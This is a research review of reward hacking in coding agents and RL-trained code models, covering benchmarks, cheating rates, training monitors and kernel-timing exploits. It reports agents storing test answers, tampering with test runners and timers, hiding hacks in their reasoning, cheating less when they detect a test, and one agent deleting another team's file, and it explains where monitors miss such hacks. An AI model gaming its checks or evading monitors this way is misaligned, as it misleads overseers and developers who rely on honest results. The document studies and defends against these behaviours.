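Clear hacking was rare on these problems, but on the nine problems with unfair tests, Codex stored answers in four, Claude Code in three and Gemini in two. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large enough to suggest that agents hack far more when an honest solution can't pass the tests.

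The withheld tests were poor at detecting reward hacking. Across the three agents, nine programs passed all the visible tests but failed a withheld one. Going by the published percentages, four of these were honest mistakes, three were heuristic solutions and only two were hacks. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed every visible and withheld test. Some of Claude's hacks failed even the visible tests, so checking only the programs that passed would have missed them.

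The language-model judges did better. On the problems with fair tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed no known case. But Gabor and colleagues had only 12 confirmed cases to test the judges on, and they just spot-checked the programs that nothing had flagged, so the judges may have missed more than the results suggest.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, use withheld tests in a different way. Their 30 tasks ask an agent to build a whole system, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test runs a query that does both. The measure is

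gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

An agent that passes every visible test and 55% of the held-out ones has a gap of 45 percentage points between the two pass rates. Nearly all agents came close to passing every visible test, but Claude Code still had gaps of about 43 to 48 points, depending on how the trial organized repeated attempts. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

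The largest gaps grew with the size of the system. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the reference program's length. The worst gap was 21 points for systems under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues call this measure the reward hacking gap, but it includes much more than hacking. One agent clearly hacked the tests by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorized test inputs. Other programs failed because features that worked separately did not share data correctly. Zhao and colleagues correctly argue that the held-out tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification passes both sets. But a program can fall short of the specification without exploiting anything. The gap is better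 evidence of how much visible tests overstate a program's quality than of how often agents hack.

### Tasks that no correct program can pass

ImpossibleBench avoids this ambiguity by using tests that an agent cannot pass honestly. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to alter existing benchmarks' tests so that they contradict the task description. If a function should return 2 for some input, the altered test might check for 3. Agents were told to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

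Some tasks have one altered test, and others keep the original test and add a contradictory copy. For tasks based on SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues checked each alteration by running the reference fix and an empty patch, which should both fail. They removed the alterations that let either one pass: 8.8% of the single altered tests and 3.4% of the contradictory pairs.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of the short LiveCodeBench problems with one altered test. These rates depend heavily on the prompt. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest prompt and 1% under the strictest. The strictest prompt had less effect on o3, which still cheated 33% of the time.

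Letting models end a SWE-bench task by flagging it for a person also reduced cheating. On contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

In general, more capable models cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. SpecBench found the opposite trend, with smaller gaps for stronger models. The results are compatible because the benchmarks measure different things. Stronger models are better at making features work together, which shrinks the SpecBench gap. They are also better at finding ways past an impossible test, though they may not use them.

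Impossible tasks are unusual, so the 76% rate doesn't show how often GPT-5 hacks ordinary tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) takes a less extreme approach by planting detectable loopholes in an existing benchmark of coding and command-line tasks. A program can then record when an agent uses a planted loophole, without a person or language model to judge, but it doesn't detect other hacks.

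### Rates in current models

The models in ImpossibleBench are more than a year old. More recent rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal's (2026) news report on the launch, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the rates for several other models.

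| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The benchmark also includes scenarios that aren't about passing tests. In one that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using.

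These rates are for finished models, so they reflect everything a developer did, including any training against cheating. They don't measure how often a model hacked during reinforcement learning or identify which reward encouraged it.

A low cheating rate may also depend on whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs normally and in 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the experiment as quick and very tentative, and the main comparison uses a single environment. Rates also depend on the benchmark, since Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 on peralice's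 unfinished benchmark, but the two were level on Gray Swan's test.

### How training on a leaky verifier produces hacking

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Duke University observed hacking as it developed. They trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters using GRPO on 1,461 hard programming problems. The reward came mainly from a test runner that loaded files the model had written, so a submission could interfere with its own evaluation. A stricter evaluator ran each solution separately, but its results did not count toward the reward.

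A hack counted as confirmed only if a detector found one of three known methods in the code, the program passed the leaky evaluator, and it failed the strict one. All three conditions matter because suspicious code might have no effect, and a program without a hack might fail the strict evaluator for an unrelated reason. The count leaves out hacks that use other methods, such as storing test answers.

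The models learned about the methods either from the prompt or from synthetic documents that they trained on before reinforcement learning. All four models began hacking in both cases. When the prompt described the methods, the pass rate on the leaky evaluator rose while the pass rate on the strict one stayed near zero. Prompts that prohibited hacking delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. After training on the documents, the two Qwen models hid or disguised about 30% of their hacks in their written reasoning, and the Llama and Gemma models hid or disguised nearly all of theirs.

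The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain why models learn to hack on hard problems. If one hack passes and seven honest attempts fail, the hack gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. The experiment doesn't show that models would discover these methods without help, because Hu and colleagues supplied knowledge of them. But a model trained on large amounts of code may already have learned how common test software works.

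### Judging the tasks before training

Alibaba's Qwen Team studied reward hacking while training its own models. *The Verification Horizon* starts with the quality of the tasks, because a test that doesn't match the task description rewards the wrong thing even without hacking. The team built a judge, an agent that explores a task's environment, runs commands and reads the tests. The judge decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The team runs it several times on each task and settles the result by vote.

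The team compared the judge's verdicts with human labels using F1, a score that is high only if the judge finds most of the relevant cases and is usually right when it reports one. With three votes from Qwen-Max, the judge scored 93.8% on clear instructions but only 75.0% on matching tests. Showing it examples raised the score for matching tests to 78.7%, and adding the reference fix raised it to 81.2%, but the score for clear instructions fell to 90.8%. Matching is harder because the judge has to work out from the source code what the tests check.

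Reinforcement learning on tasks the judge approved gave better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro than training without the filter, and similar results on SWE-bench Verified. The judge also found many more flawed tasks among those a model never solved. A trainer who sees only failures might conclude that such a task is too hard when its tests are actually wrong.

### Which behaviors went with success

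The Qwen Team removed later commits from the project histories and disabled network access where tasks didn't need it. The team then reviewed what its Qwen-Turbo model did during training tasks. On average, 59.99% of attempts passed.

| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate | Difference from average, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |
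| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Looking up an outside fix | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |
| Retrieving a solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |

The Qwen Team concludes that its precautions had reduced the benefit of several known shortcuts, but that searching for an existing solution could still help an agent pass. The conclusion about searching is plausible, because a retrieved solution is likely to pass. The evidence that the precautions worked is weaker. An agent may start tampering only after honest attempts have failed, in which case tampering would be associated with low pass rates even if it sometimes worked. The correlations are also weak, ranging from −0.113 to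 +0.054.

The reward reinforces any attempt that passes the tests. Over 40% of the attempts that involved tampering passed, and each of those earned the same reward as a genuine repair.

### Monitoring during training

Tests check only the final state of the code. The Qwen Team added a monitor that examines the whole attempt, including commands, network access, files and edits. It looks for a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening pages that reveal the merged fix, and lowers the reward when it finds one. Periodically during training, a reviewing agent inspects a sample of recent attempts, favoring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. When the agent repeatedly finds a new shortcut, the team adds the pattern to the list.

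The team compared models trained with and without the monitor. In the table, a patch that passed counts as a clean pass if it didn't trigger the monitor and a hacked pass if it did.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, monitor | Hacked passes, no monitor | Hacked passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% | 64.98% | 41.35% | 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% | 66.33% | 23.76% | 0.84% |
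| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% | 50.27% | 20.61% | 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% |

The ordinary test score, which counts both clean and hacked passes, averaged 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it. Anyone comparing only these scores would have chosen the unmonitored model, even though about 42% of its passes were hacked.

Only part of the rise in clean passes from 40.22% to 60.53% can be read as the model getting better at repair. Without the monitor, the clean pass rate fell sharply late in training, so some of the difference is damage that the monitor prevented. The unmonitored model might also have been able to solve some of the tasks it hacked.

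The 0.56% is best read as a minimum, because the monitor that decided what counted as hacked also supplied the penalty during training. A model could lower its measured hacking by giving up shortcuts or by switching to ones the monitor doesn't recognize, and both would look the same in the table. A separate review by people or a different detector would help distinguish them. Monitors can miss cheating. In ImpossibleBench, the language models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

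### Does any fixed reward last?

The Qwen Team concludes from this work that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". It argues that every computable reward is only a proxy for what people want, and that training pushes a policy toward cases where the two differ. A more capable policy finds more of these cases, and eventually the reward stops guiding improvement, so the team argues that the verifier has to change along with the policy.

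The claim that every reward is a proxy is convincing for most software work, because people often can't state everything they expect from a program until they see one that does something else. For a task such as sorting a list, though, a short specification can capture nearly everything anyone wants. *The Verification Horizon* also supports the claim with Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given nontrivial property of behavior. The theorem is less relevant than it sounds, because a verifier doesn't have to decide every case. It can accept only programs that come with a proof of correctness that a computer can check.

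Whether training finds a difference between the proxy and the goal depends on the kind of difference. The unmonitored Qwen run and the experiments by Hu and colleagues are good evidence that it can find some. In Zhang's experiment in the last section, errors that weak tests rewarded did not become more common, which is evidence that it doesn't always. Methods for looking up fixes or disrupting a test runner are probably a greater risk than such errors, because they work on many tasks. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which the Qwen paper cites when it calls hacking inevitable, shows only that a harmful change of policy exists.

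Evidence on whether more capable models hack more is mixed. The ImpossibleBench results generally suggest that they do. In the experiments that supplied synthetic documents, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also hacked more than the 7-billion-parameter one. But some of the most capable models had the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test, and Gabor and colleagues found that Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they improved. They caution that newer models may still hack on harder tasks than their benchmark contains. The comparisons between released models can't settle the question, because developers changed the training as well as the capability. A better test would train models of many sizes on the same reward.

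A fixed reward can also stop working without any hacking, once every attempt at a task passes. Harder tasks can then fix the problem without a change to the scoring rule.

Preventing reward hacking requires a better verifier. In the Qwen Team's work on web pages, judges that looked at source code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the model learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the working page avoided this problem and led to better pages. This example supports replacing a weak verifier with a stronger one, but it doesn't show that the stronger one must keep changing.

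The monitoring experiment has the same gap. The team compared an updated monitor with no monitor, but not with one whose list of patterns stayed fixed, so we can't tell how much the updates contributed. Updates can also make a verifier worse. In the same paper, an agent that grades whole codebases picked the best candidate 67.4% of the time with the fourth version of its instructions, but only 59.6% of the time with a more detailed fifth version.

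The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the Qwen Team's. A reward based only on test results can fail badly when an agent has access to reusable shortcuts, and developers should expect to find some of those shortcuts only after training begins. They have good reason to keep inspecting attempts and to repair the verifier when it fails, but the evidence doesn't rule out that a verifier that never changes could work for a well-specified task.

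### Does hacking spread?

Learning to hack rewards may also change a model's behavior in other situations. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of hacking in harmless tasks, and one of them, GPT-4.1, also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as resisting shutdown. This was supervised training on written examples, so it doesn't establish that rewards from tests have the same effect. Faisal reports that in Anthropic research from August 2026, learning to cheat during training similarly led to more serious misalignment later.

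Hacking can also pass between agents without further training. Hu and colleagues gave other models code that their hacking models had written for different tasks, and asked them to use it as a reference. With five such examples, 73.6% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were confirmed hacks, compared with 15.7% of Claude Opus 5's and 0.2% of GPT-5.5's. Code review reduced the number of hacks that got through, but separate reviewing agents rejected some genuine solutions.

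*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found the same kind of copying in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with no record of earlier work, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

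## Rewards for faster code

Two programs that pass the same tests can differ greatly in speed. Speed matters a great deal for kernels, the small routines that graphics processors (GPUs) run many times in parallel, because faster kernels make AI models cheaper to run. Few programmers can write fast kernels, so several groups have trained language models to write them, using a reward that includes measured speed.

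Much of this work uses KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. In each task, the model is given a working program in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and must write a faster one that gives the same outputs. The verifier runs both programs on random inputs and compares the outputs. If they match, it times both programs and divides the original program's time by the new program's time to get the speedup. A program that takes 4 milliseconds instead of 6 has a speedup of 1.5.

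In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) give an incorrect program 0 and a correct one 0.3 plus its speedup, so this program would score 1.8. When they raised the fixed 0.3 to 1, the model concentrated on writing correct kernels and explored faster ones less. The reward also stopped rising when they removed the fixed part entirely.

### How speed differs from a test result

Unlike a test result, which can't exceed a pass, a speedup has no upper limit. Suppose a model writes eight correct kernels. Seven have real speedups of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, and a timing error gives the eighth a false speedup of 18. The table shows some of the GRPO advantages when the reward is the raw speedup and when it is the speedup capped at 3.

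| Measured speedup | Advantage without a cap | Advantage with a cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.42 | −0.77 |
| 1.5 | −0.33 | +0.06 |
| 18 (false) | +2.64 | +2.56 |

Without the cap, the false result makes a real 50% improvement look like a failure, and the model learns almost nothing about which of the legitimate kernels is better. The cap restores most of that information, but the false result still gets by far the largest advantage.

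Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, use this cap of 3 to limit the effect of timing errors. The speed reward in *AMDKernelVault* stops growing at a speedup of 4. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) sets the limit at 16 and uses a logarithm, so each doubling of speed below that limit adds the same amount to the reward.

Speed measurements are also noisy. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, found that the running time of the same program varied enough to disturb training. They gave each test its own GPU and ran the old and new programs in random order, repeating this for 30 minutes. They then split the measurements into seven groups and used the median of the group averages. If a speedup was above 3x, or more than twice the previous best, they required a measurement on a second GPU to agree to within 10%.

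Short tasks are especially hard to time. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, reports that dozens of tasks finished in microseconds, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could hide the difference between a good kernel and a bad one. The update enlarged the inputs, which lengthened one task from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

Finally, a measured speedup depends on when the timer starts and stops, whether data from an earlier run is still in fast memory, and which program serves as the baseline. If any of these is chosen wrongly, repeating the measurement won't correct the error.

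### CUDA-L1 and the false 18-fold speedup

Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, to write faster programs in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. They first fine-tuned it on working examples, then trained it using GRPO with the speedup as the reward. Each prompt included earlier programs and their speedups, so the model could compare them before writing a new one.

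The first version of the paper reported an average speedup of 17.7x across KernelBench and a maximum of 449x. Much of this speedup came from a flaw in how the benchmark measured time. A program can send work to the GPU through several queues, called streams, but the benchmark timed only the main one. If a program put work on another stream, the timer could stop before that work had finished. Of the 250 generated programs, 82 (32.8%) exploited this flaw, which produced a false overall speedup of about 18x.

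Li and colleagues had been looking for reward hacking. During training they found programs that made the problem smaller or returned stored results, and they added rules against both to the prompt. Their noise controls could not reveal the timing gap, because a second GPU with the same timer would produce the same false result.

Outside programmers who checked some of the results raised the problem on the *CUDA-L1* discussion page at Hugging Face. They also objected to weak baselines and to programs that gained speed by switching on existing PyTorch features. One of them retested five programs and found speedups below 1.5x after correcting for these problems. The CUDA-L1 team replied that it had added stronger baselines and fixed the synchronization. The timer now waits for the work on every stream before it stops.

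| Speedup on an A100 GPU | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.7 | 3.12 |
| Median | 1.81 | 1.42 |
| Largest | 449 | 120 |

The mean speedup fell by more than 80% and the median by about a fifth. The median is a better measure of the remaining speedup, since a single program with a speedup of 120 adds almost 0.5 to the mean of 250 programs.

The number of programs that count as faster also depends on the baseline. In the corrected results, 226 of the 250 programs were more than 1% faster than ordinary PyTorch. When the baseline used CUDA Graphs, a feature that reduces the overhead of starting kernels, only 147 of 229 passed that threshold. The model had also trained on KernelBench's tasks, so these results are better evidence of how well it optimized those 250 programs than of how well it would optimize new ones.

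### Why weaker models hacked more

When Baronio and colleagues trained a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it often hacked the reward. It copied the PyTorch program it was supposed to replace, or wrote a faulty kernel that fell back on that program when the kernel failed. A copy gives the right outputs at the original speed, so it scores 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3.

Their explanation is that when a model can't write a correct kernel, the hacked attempt is often the only one that earns any reward. In their groups of 16 attempts, if one is a copy and the other 15 fail, the copy's advantage is √15, or about +3.87. A smaller reward for copying would not reduce this advantage, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The copy would get +3.87 even if it scored only 0.1.

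Suppose instead that four of the 16 kernels are correct and twice as fast as PyTorch, one is a copy, and 11 fail. The four real kernels each get an advantage of +1.65, and the copy gets +0.64. Training still encourages copying, but it encourages real kernels more. This advantage over copying depends on the real kernels being fast. A correct kernel that runs at half of PyTorch's speed gets a raw score of 0.8, which is lower than the copy's raw score.

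The arithmetic makes the explanation convincing, but Baronio and colleagues did not test it separately from their other changes. They switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, which still found a shortcut. When a task combined a slow operation with several fast ones, it rewrote only the fast ones and left the slow one to PyTorch. They then made their checks stricter, giving a score of 0 to any program that used PyTorch's own operations or contained a fallback.

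They also fixed a fault in the benchmark that let a kernel pass after computing only part of the answer. The kernel could be given memory that still held the reference program's correct output, so they ran the kernel before the reference program.

The finished model, Kevin, was trained on 180 tasks and tested on 100 others. For each test task it made 16 series of up to eight attempts, revising its program after seeing the results. It produced a correct kernel for 82% of the tasks, up from 56% before training. The average speedup of its best kernels over PyTorch, counting failures as 0, rose from 0.53 to 1.10. A typical single series averaged only 0.40, so the trained model's kernels are faster than PyTorch on average only if someone can test many of them and keep the fastest.

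In CUDA-L1, the hacking arose because false speedups were larger than real ones. Honest successes were not scarce, since 249 of the 250 final programs counted as correct. A stronger model therefore reduces hacking caused by a shortage of honest successes, but preventing false speedups requires a better timer.

### Fine-tuning GPT-5

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) at Makora, a company that builds tools for generating kernels, started with a much stronger model. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, they trained GPT-5 to write in Triton, a simpler GPU programming language than CUDA. They identified six kinds of hack.

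| Name | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the existing PyTorch operation |
| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch do the work, then copies the result with a custom kernel |
| No-op kernel | Uses a kernel for a step that changes nothing, such as adding zero |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result |
| Ghost optimization | Includes a fast kernel in a branch that never runs |
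| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel and never calls it |

In each of these cases, the program appears to contain a new kernel while PyTorch actually does the computation, so the output is correct but the optimization is missing. None of them interferes with the timer.

Makora used two defenses against reward hacks. The first was an automatic check that followed the names in the code from the program's entry point to see whether they led to a kernel. A program that failed got a reward of 0. This check caught kernels that the program never referred to, but it could miss a kernel in a branch that never ran. A second GPT-5 therefore read each program that passed and looked for both known and unfamiliar hacks. This judge and the model in training were versions of the same model, so they may overlook some of the same problems.

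Liu and colleagues instead record which kernels run, and reject any program that runs none. This would catch a ghost optimization but not a kernel that runs and does nothing useful. They found that on the simplest KernelBench tasks, about 10% of the programs from an earlier model, AutoTriton, were hacks, even though AutoTriton's reward required each program to contain the marker for a Triton kernel.

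With both defenses in place, the share of 264 problems that GPT-5 solved in one attempt rose from 43.7% to 77.0%. The share on which its kernel beat TorchInductor, PyTorch's own compiler, rose much less, from 14.8% to 21.8%. Its correct kernels were still slower on average than the compiler's code, running at 0.81 times its speed, up from 0.73.

The shape of the reward helps explain this. Tehrani and colleagues convert speedup into a score between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve. A correct kernel that matches the compiler's speed scores 0.55, and one that is twice as fast scores 0.77. Going from a wrong kernel to a correct one raises the reward more than doubling the kernel's speed does. The curve also limits how much a false measurement can raise the reward, since a speedup of 18 scores just under 1. The problems that the model learned to solve later may also have been harder to speed up,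 which would lower the average.

A reward can also favor real but trivial improvements, which Liu and colleagues call lazy optimization. On KernelBench's second level, AutoTriton's kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch on 30.6% of tasks, but at least 1.2 times as fast on only 9.2%. To encourage larger gains, they added a reward based on a profiler, a tool that shows which operations take up the running time.

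### Hacks without training: SOL-ExecBench

NVIDIA's researchers found similar behavior in agents they were not training. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, released in March 2026, had agents optimize kernels for a benchmark of 235 problems from recent AI models. Automatic checks and a language model judge flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5%. These were the most common exploits:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
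|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Changing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to a stream the timer doesn't watch | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning stored outputs | 67 | 1.6% |

This was an evaluation, so the benchmark's score did not train the agents to cheat. But they knew the goal was speed, and they could build on earlier solutions. The result suggests that a capable model may already use these methods when training for speed begins, and the reward would then make them more common.

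The 14.5% isn't comparable with the 32.8% in CUDA-L1, because NVIDIA counted every submission, while the CUDA-L1 figure covers the programs that remained after training had selected for measured speed. Whether the most common exploit, lower precision, counts as cheating also depends partly on the definition. Some tasks don't need full precision, and Lin and colleagues allow less if the results stay within tight limits.

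### What a speed reward needs

A speed reward should count only the speed of correct programs, and the timed run must do the same work that was checked for correctness. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents reported speedups of more than 1,000 times from kernels that computed an answer once and then returned the stored copy. Lin and colleagues prevent this by copying the inputs to new memory addresses for every timed run and repeating the correctness check with different random inputs. They also clear the GPU's cache before each run and hold its clock speed constant.

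The timer has to measure all the work, and the program must not be able to tamper with it. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timing in a separate process and measures each kernel inside the complete AI system that would use it. NVIDIA's benchmark bans extra streams, which closes the loophole CUDA-L1 exploited but also rejects some legitimate optimizations.

Hardware limits offer a check that doesn't depend on anticipating a particular hack. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion operations. The Stanford lab calculates that an NVIDIA H100 GPU needs at least 0.138 milliseconds for this at the precision it considers, so any faster measurement for an ordinary multiplication is suspect. NVIDIA builds such a limit into its score:

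score = (B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L)),

where T is the new kernel's time, B is the baseline's time and L is the estimated limit. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67 and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A false 18-fold speedup would mean a time of 5.6 microseconds, and NVIDIA would treat it as a reason to inspect the kernel. A false time of 60 microseconds would pass this check. A few honest programs may also beat the estimate, because it ignores shortcuts that depend on the values in the data.

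Distance from the hardware limit is also a better guide to a kernel's quality than speedup over PyTorch, which may be large just because the baseline was slow. Across NVIDIA's tests, the two measures had almost no correlation (0.10), and a kernel ten times as fast as PyTorch could still be more than ten times slower than the hardware allows.

Even with all these checks, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends inspecting any high-scoring kernel, because new exploits kept appearing after it fixed the known ones. CUDA-L1 is a good reason to do this before training on the reward, since its timing gap affected about a third of the programs and persisted in every repeated measurement.

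## Coverage and mutation score as rewards for writing tests

In most of the training runs described so far, a model writes code and existing tests determine its reward. Training a model to write good tests requires a way to score the tests themselves. It isn't enough to reward a test when a correct program passes it, because a correct program also passes a test that checks nothing. Researchers therefore also reward tests for coverage, the share of a program they execute, or for mutation score, the share of deliberately planted bugs they catch.

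### What coverage counts

Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests reach, such as the true and false outcomes of an `if`. Edge coverage is the share of transitions between blocks that the tests take, where a block is a stretch of code that always runs straight through. Work on test writing mostly uses line and branch coverage, while edge coverage is common in fuzzing, which the next section covers.

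Suppose a shop charges 5 for delivery unless the order comes to at least 50:

```
def delivery_fee(total):
    fee = 5
    if total >= 50:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

An order of 80 runs all four lines inside the function, so line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is 50% because the condition is never false. The function has three blocks: the first two lines, the line that sets the fee to 0, and the return. Three transitions, or edges, connect them, since the program can also skip the middle block. The order of 80 uses two of the three edges, so edge coverage is 67%. Adding an order of 20 brings all three measures to 100%.

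### What planted bugs add

A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate change. A test catches the mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants that a test suite catches.

Five possible mutants of the delivery function change the 5 to 6, the 0 to 1, the 50 to 51, `>=` to `>`, and `>=` to `<`.

| Tests | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutants caught |
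|---|---|---|---|
| An order of 80 returns some value | 100% | 50% | 0 of 5 |
| Orders of 80 and 20 each return some value | 100% | 100% | 0 of 5 |
| 80 returns 0, and 20 returns 5 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| 80 returns 0, 20 returns 5, and 50 returns 0 | 100% | 100% | 5 of 5 |

The second suite runs every line and branch, but it would still pass if the function charged every customer the wrong amount. Checking the exact fees catches three mutants. The other two differ from the original function only for orders at or just above 50, so they survive until a test tries that boundary.

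Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, found a real case that is almost as extreme. Tests that a language model wrote for a Java function reached 100% line and branch coverage but a mutation score of only 4%. This result comes from a single function, so it doesn't show how far apart the two measures usually are.

In another function, which checks dates, one mutant wrongly rejects April 1. It can survive because the model tended to test impossible days, such as April 0, and days well inside the month, which don't reveal the fault. The team's system, MUTGEN, describes the mutants in the prompt and does not train the model. With these descriptions, the model wrote 13 tests that caught 70% of the date function's 30 mutants.

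Mutation score is also flawed, because some mutants behave exactly like the original program and no test can catch them. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of a loop that counts up by one and stops when the counter equals 10. Changing "equals" to "is at least" does not change the loop's behavior. No algorithm can identify all such mutants, so a suite that scores 90% may already catch every mutant that a test can catch.

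### Do these measures predict real bugs?

Inozemtseva and Holmes examined whether coverage predicts how many mutants a test suite catches. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests for five large Java programs. Suites with higher coverage caught more mutants, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted no better than simple ones. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but shouldn't be a quality target, which is what it becomes when used as a training reward.

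Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, a team that includes Holmes, dispute this analysis in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They argue that researchers should not hold suite size fixed, and they point to an earlier study of 250 Java projects that found a strong correlation between coverage and mutants caught. Studies also disagree about how well mutation score predicts the detection of real bugs. One study of 357 real bugs found that it was a better predictor than coverage, while another found only a weak link once it fixed the suite size. Chen's team built its own suites for 231 real bugs. Suites that caught a given share of mutants found more of the bugs than suites that covered the same share of code, but they were also much larger.

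None of these studies trained a model, and training could weaken the link between coverage and bugs. Developers usually run a line of code to check its result, but a reward for coverage alone is the same whether or not the test checks anything.

### Predicted coverage and measured coverage

*PyTester* (2024), an early system, combined coverage with rewards for correct syntax and for tests that run. *Automated Unit Test Generation via Chain-of-Thought Prompt and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes TestCTRL, which uses predicted coverage as a reward. A separate language model learns to predict how many of a function's lines a test will cover. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model, first learns from examples that state a function's purpose and suggest inputs. PPO then trains it to raise the predicted coverage. On Defects4J, a collection of real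 Java bugs, TestCTRL reached higher line and branch coverage than competing systems.

Prediction is faster than running the tests, but the policy may learn to write tests that the predictor overrates. In *TestDecision*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrained TestCTRL on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and ran the tests it wrote. Training raised branch coverage from 43.2% to 56.0%, but it lowered line coverage from 51.4% to 43.1% and the share of tests that ran without an error from 16.9% to 12.0%. These results fit the concern about overrated tests, although they come from a competing team's version of the method.

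In *RM-RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a new test will run, add coverage and catch more mutants. Its average F1 score was 0.69, so a policy trained on its predictions would often receive the wrong reward.

TestDecision measures coverage by running every test. It builds a suite one test at a time, and before each step it adds a comment to every line of the function that the earlier tests haven't reached. The model then writes one new test, and the reward is

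(lines covered after the test − lines covered before it) / (all lines − lines covered before it)

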